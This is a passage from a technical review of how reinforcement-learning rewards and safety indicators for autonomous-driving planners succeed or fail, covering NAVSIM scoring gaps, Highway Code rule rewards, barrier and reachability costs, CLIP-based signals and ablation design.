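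NAVSIM checks whether a plan follows the correct direction of travel, but gives the result zero weight in its overall score, PDMS. In 42 pairs of plans built to match on everything PDMS scores, one plan in each pair travelled against traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The scores differed by 0.00002.

**Thresholds.** The comfort check failed in only 0.14% of evaluations, so it almost never distinguished one plan from another. After reinforcement learning, the planner Plan-R1 scored higher overall on nuPlan and stayed on the road more often. Its sharpest changes in acceleration also became sharper, but the share of trips that passed the comfort check barely changed. NAVSIM's yes/no TTC check has the same limitation.

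In NAVSIM, a simulated controller steers and accelerates the car to follow the plan approximately, which smooths out much of the plan's unevenness. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's plans directly removed 70 to 74% of the heading jitter but changed average PDMS by less than 0.01. A policy trained on this score therefore gains almost nothing by planning a smooth path.

The controller also affected safety. The planners drove 288 difficult scenes in WorldEngine, a simulator in which the planner replans every half second. They drove first with the tracking controller, then with the car moved exactly as each plan specified. The table gives PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

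| Planner | Tracking controller | Exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Training improved three of the four planners when they ran with the controller, but made them worse when their plans were played back exactly without it. For Qwen-Drive, training cut the number of scenes in which it left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 in exact playback.

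The way Qwen-Drive replans seems to partly explain its lower scores. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed each plan for only half a second before a new one replaced it. On average, the new plan set a speed about 2.2 metres per second higher than the old plan had set for the same moment, so the slowdown kept being postponed. The researchers did not establish how much this contributed.

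The ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive results look like a trade-off, because the planners improved on what PDMS measures and got worse on what it leaves out. There is no evidence that driving the wrong way raised their scores. The reversal under playback is closer to exploitation, because the gain depended on one way of executing the plans.

NoRD's improvement held under both conditions, but NoRD started from a much lower level. After training, its direction compliance was still slightly below that of the smaller ReCogDrive, whose compliance had declined. The progress component of the score can also be misleading. NoRD's progress score rose even though its plans became slower and shorter. This is because a plan that fails a main safety check counts as making no progress, and the share of NoRD's plans that passed these checks rose by about 11 percentage points.

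Some of these losses appear in the broader EPDMS, which includes direction and more comfort checks. On NAVSIM's difficult two-stage test, EPDMS did not clearly change for ReCogDrive or Qwen-Drive and rose from 0.178 to 0.257 for NoRD. In the real scenes, the larger ReCogDrive's score for comfort across successive plans fell from 0.769 to 0.204.

### Training on rules from the UK Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks:

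- **Safe speed:** the car must stay below a limit that depends on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- **Following distance:** the car must keep a stopping distance, which the code lengthens for conditions such as a wet road.
- **Priority:** the car must start to slow down when it has to give way, for example to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

The policy is a 2-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image, the car's state and a navigation instruction. It first learned to imitate a rule-based driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA. In the second stage, the program sampled four actions for each image, predicted where each would take the car a moment later, and applied the checks. Each action got 1 for every rule it satisfied and −1 for every rule it broke, and these scores were averaged over the rules that applied. The reward was this average minus the squared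 difference between the action and the rule-based driver's action.

The table gives the share of relevant images on which the policy passed each check, converted from the paper's compliance scores. The results after reinforcement learning come from the best of three training methods, a variant of GRPO.

| Rule | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
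| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority | 0% | 100% |

The speed rule helped most on icy roads, where the imitation policy passed only 43.6% of the time. The driver it had copied didn't always slow down enough for ice, so imitation alone could not teach the rule. Following distance hardly improved, and its violation rate fluctuated between 8 and 16% during training. Dagda and colleagues say this is because following distance depends on what other vehicles do.

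These are improvements in following the rules as written, but it is uncertain how far they extend to driving, because the policy never controlled a car in the tests. It predicted actions for about 3,600 stored images, and the same checker that had supplied the reward scored those actions. A second model extracts facts such as "a pedestrian is crossing" from each image. If it misses the pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the predicted action can't count as a violation in training or in the test.

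The best policy also braked more than the others. On straight roads it braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, while the other two methods braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. Slowing down helps satisfy all three rules. A test on stored images can't show whether the extra braking would obstruct traffic.

Dagda and colleagues retrained the policy three times, leaving one rule out of the reward each time.

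| Rule left out | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The following-distance column supports this, since violations rose only when that rule was missing. The priority column doesn't support it, because leaving out either of the other rules raised priority violations almost as much as leaving out the priority rule itself. The policy may need all three rules to learn to brake enough.

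The earlier compliance score implies distance violations on about 10% of the relevant images, while this table gives 5.9%, perhaps because it divides by all images. The experiment did not include a policy trained without any rules. The second stage continued to train the policy on the rule-based driver's actions, and the policy's average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%. Some of the improvement in compliance may therefore come from better imitation.

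### Three substitutes for simple checks

Some researchers replace TTC or distance thresholds with measures that include more of the physics. The table compares three of them.

| Substitute | What it needs to know | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control-barrier reward | Every vehicle's size, position and speed, its next acceleration and steering, and the road edges | When the code has to guess what a human driver will do next |
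| Risk-aware objective | Sizes and speeds, limits on acceleration and braking, and the type of encounter | When the code picks the wrong type of encounter, or the danger is the road edge |
| Reachability cost | The obstacle's position and how the car behaves near the limit of its grip | On surfaces, speeds or obstacles that are missing from the data |

All three can still fail silently, because an undetected obstacle adds nothing to any of them.

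### The control-barrier reward

A control barrier function *h* measures how far the car is from danger, such as the clearance between two vehicles. The clearance may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. Leaving out a small correction term, the condition is

$$\psi = \Delta t\,\dot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2\,\ddot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

Here Δ*t* is the time step, $\dot h$ is the clearance's rate of change, and $\ddot h$ is the rate of change of $\dot h$. The designer chooses α, a function that increases with the clearance. Engineers normally use this condition to override unsafe actions at run time, but *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses it as a penalty. The penalty is zero when the condition holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum.

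Suppose a gap of 4.9 metres is closing at 5 metres per second, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and α(*h*) is 0.1*h*. If neither car changes speed, ψ is −0.5 + 0.49 = −0.01, and the policy receives a penalty. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the middle term adds 0.025, ψ becomes 0.015, and the penalty disappears. Without the middle term, the condition in this example would require a TTC of at least 1 second. The barrier reward is therefore similar to a TTC penalty, but it also accounts for the action the policy has just chosen.

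Xu and Alrifaee compared the barrier reward with penalties for short TTC and short distance. They trained policies to drive several connected cars through a four-way intersection and tried a range of thresholds for each penalty. Each test lasted 60 seconds. A car earned 1 point for reaching its exit, lost 1 for a collision, and lost a small amount for uncomfortable driving.

| Penalty | Average total over all settings | Standard deviation | Best total |
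|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| TTC | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier reward worked at nearly any setting, which was its main advantage, but a well-tuned TTC penalty performed almost as well. The best TTC threshold was 6 seconds, the highest that Xu and Alrifaee tried, so a higher one might have done better. The TTC and distance penalties also had a second setting, the distance to the road edge at which a penalty began, so their low averages reflect poor choices of that setting as well as of the TTC or distance threshold.

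The totals don't separate collisions from arrivals, so a score near 8 could mean eight arrivals and no collisions, or twenty arrivals and twelve collisions. The simulated cars were also miniatures, with 16 centimetres between the axles and a top speed of 1 metre per second, so the thresholds can't be applied to full-sized traffic.

The program controlled every car in the experiment, so it had access to their upcoming actions. Among human drivers, it would have to predict those actions. All three rewards also averaged the vehicle penalty over the other cars. With ten other cars, the worst possible encounter with one adds only a tenth of the maximum vehicle penalty. A designer could avoid this by using the largest penalty instead of the average.

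### The risk-aware objective

The risk term in Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward uses only the most dangerous road user or obstacle. An elliptical zone surrounds each road user or obstacle. The penalty is highest where the vehicle's outline would touch the object's, and it fades almost to zero at the desired clearance. One version of the zone has a fixed size, 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, and another grows with speed.

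The speed-dependent clearance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. It assumes that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes gently:

$$r = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, ρ its reaction time, *a* its maximum acceleration and *b*_min its gentle braking rate; *b*_max is the lead vehicle's hardest braking rate. With the paper's settings (ρ = 0.3 seconds, and *a* = 6, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared), two cars at 5 metres per second need a clearance of 6 metres, or a headway of 1.2 seconds. The term therefore covers close following at equal speeds, which TTC misses. For crossing vehicles, Abouelazm and colleagues use TTC with a logarithmic penalty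 that starts at 7 seconds and reaches its cap of 1 at 0.7 seconds.

One policy trained with the risk term and the other without it, and the rest of their reward was the same. The table shows how trips ended at intersections that neither policy had trained on.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
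| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The collision rate falls by an average of 21 percentage points, which appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure of 21%. These two policies differ only in the risk term, so the reduction can be credited to it.

In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points, but departures from the road rose by 12.8 points, offsetting more than half of the gain. More trips still succeeded overall. The risk term covers vehicles and obstacles but not the road edge. Steering away from another car lowers the risk penalty, and a separate penalty applies only once the policy's own vehicle leaves the road.

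The experiment has no version with a plain TTC or headway penalty, so although it shows that penalising risk helps, it doesn't show that this objective works better than a simpler check.

### The cost based on reachable safe states

TTC does not measure whether the car can still avoid the collision. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. Its TTC is 1.7 seconds on any surface. On a dry road, the car can stop in about 14 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. On a slippery road with a grip coefficient of 0.3, it needs about 38 metres, so it can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

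Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, takes this into account. It starts from a function *h* that is positive when the car is in an unsafe state. It then finds the worst value that *h* will reach if the car takes the best available actions from now on:

$$V(x) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(x_t)$$

Here *x* is the current state and π is a way of driving from that state. If *V* is zero or less, the car can still avoid unsafe states. If *V* is positive, the car can no longer avoid an unsafe state, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The full method also accounts for disturbances such as an uneven surface.

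In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues define *h* from two dangers: overlap with an obstacle and loss of stability in a skid. Calculating *V* exactly would take too long for a realistic car, so they trained a network to estimate it. The data came from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers. The training penalty is zero when *V* is zero or less, then rises to a maximum of 1 as *V* increases.

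To test the forward-looking part, they trained a second policy whose cost used *h* for the current moment instead of *V*. Over ten random seeds, neither policy hit the obstacle. The policy trained on *V* passed the obstacle and returned safely to its lane every time, while the other did so in 70% of runs. This suggests that training on *V* improves control after the swerve. If each seed produced one run, the difference is three runs, which could be chance.

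Jiang and colleagues also tested the first policy on a real car at about 15 metres per second on a slippery surface. It turned less violently than a conventional planner and controller, with a peak rotation rate of 15.5 degrees per second against 32.1. The comparison changes the whole driving system, so it is weak evidence of the penalty's own effect.

Both the simulation and the road test had one stationary obstacle on a straight road, and the policy controlled only the steering. Moving traffic would require far more data. In situations unlike the test drivers' manoeuvres, the network could wrongly estimate that a safe way out exists, and the penalty would then be zero.

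### Fewer catastrophes without earlier warning

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) replaced the hand-written formula with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. They wrote descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier. They added the good-driving score to the reward as a small bonus and used the danger score to help update the penalty weight in constrained training. The simulator still recorded the actual cost when the car collided.

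They compared this method with ordinary constrained training in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with adjustable roads and traffic. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its total cost exceeded 100, four times the training limit.

| MetaDrive setting | Ordinary constrained training | With CLIP scores | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
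| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

On the Hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the catastrophe rate fell by more than a third. Tetteh and Fleming found no support for the natural explanation, that CLIP detected danger in the images before the simulator recorded a collision, when they tested it in another environment, a simulated racing track.

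The early-warning test measured how often the danger score was higher shortly before a collision than at other moments. Chance would give 0.5, and a useful warning should score well above that. The results ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 for warning periods of 1 to 40 steps, so the danger score tended to be lower before a collision. The score for good driving also fell, as it should for a warning, but the pattern weakened in comparisons within the same episode. The test was not run in MetaDrive, so early warning there remains possible but unproven.

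The danger score also had almost no effect on training. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the penalty weights without it, no weight changed by more than 0.00036. The program averaged the score over thousands of steps before using it, which removed any information about when the danger occurred.

That leaves the bonus for good driving as the likely cause of the improvement, but perhaps not for the intended reason. In separate tests on the Hard setting, the factor meant to switch the bonus on and off stayed close to its maximum. If the score also varied little, the policy received roughly the same small bonus at every step, whatever it did. The trained policies were also less active. In 28.6% of their episodes, they had no collisions but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% under ordinary training. Some of the reduction may therefore come from driving less.

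The size of the effect is uncertain too. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same method and settings, and its catastrophe rate on Hard differed from the first set's by 8.2 percentage points. For the four random seeds both sets used, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement.

### Testing an indicator by ablation

A better outcome, as in the MetaDrive result, doesn't prove that an indicator works as intended, because the policy may have become slower or benefited from some other part of the training. A designer can test this with an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and training again. For a TTC penalty, the designer could train four versions with the same data, training time and settings.

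| Version | What a comparison with the full reward tests |
|---|---|
| Full reward | – |
| TTC penalty removed | whether the penalty has any effect |
| TTC penalty replaced by a penalty on speed, tuned to give the same average speed | whether it does more than slow the car down |
| TTC penalty replaced by its average value at every step | whether its timing matters |

The last version would also work as a test of Tetteh and Fleming's bonus. If a constant bonus reduced catastrophes as much as the CLIP scores did, the content of the images would not explain the improvement.

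Removing the TTC penalty is the most common test, and often the only one, but it can't distinguish a policy that reacts to danger from one that always drives slowly. Replacing the TTC penalty with a speed penalty helps separate the two. If the TTC penalty works as intended, a policy trained with the full reward should have fewer collisions than one trained with the speed penalty at the same average speed.

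The designer should also break the results down by hazard. Adding a TTC check that covers only road users should reduce collisions with other vehicles and leave collisions with debris about the same. If both fall equally, the policy has probably become more cautious in general. The designer should count collisions per kilometre, because a policy trained to keep TTC high will look good on any test that uses TTC.

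Each version needs several training runs because results vary from one run to the next. With three runs per version, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the penalty has no effect, the probability that every run with it beats every run without it is 1 in 20. With five runs per version, the probability is 1 in 252.

The versions must also match in everything except the indicator. On the racing track, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary policy with closely matched settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. The method therefore looked harmful or helpful depending on the baseline. Neither comparison is strong evidence about safety, because none of the policies on that track completed the first stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly driven less.
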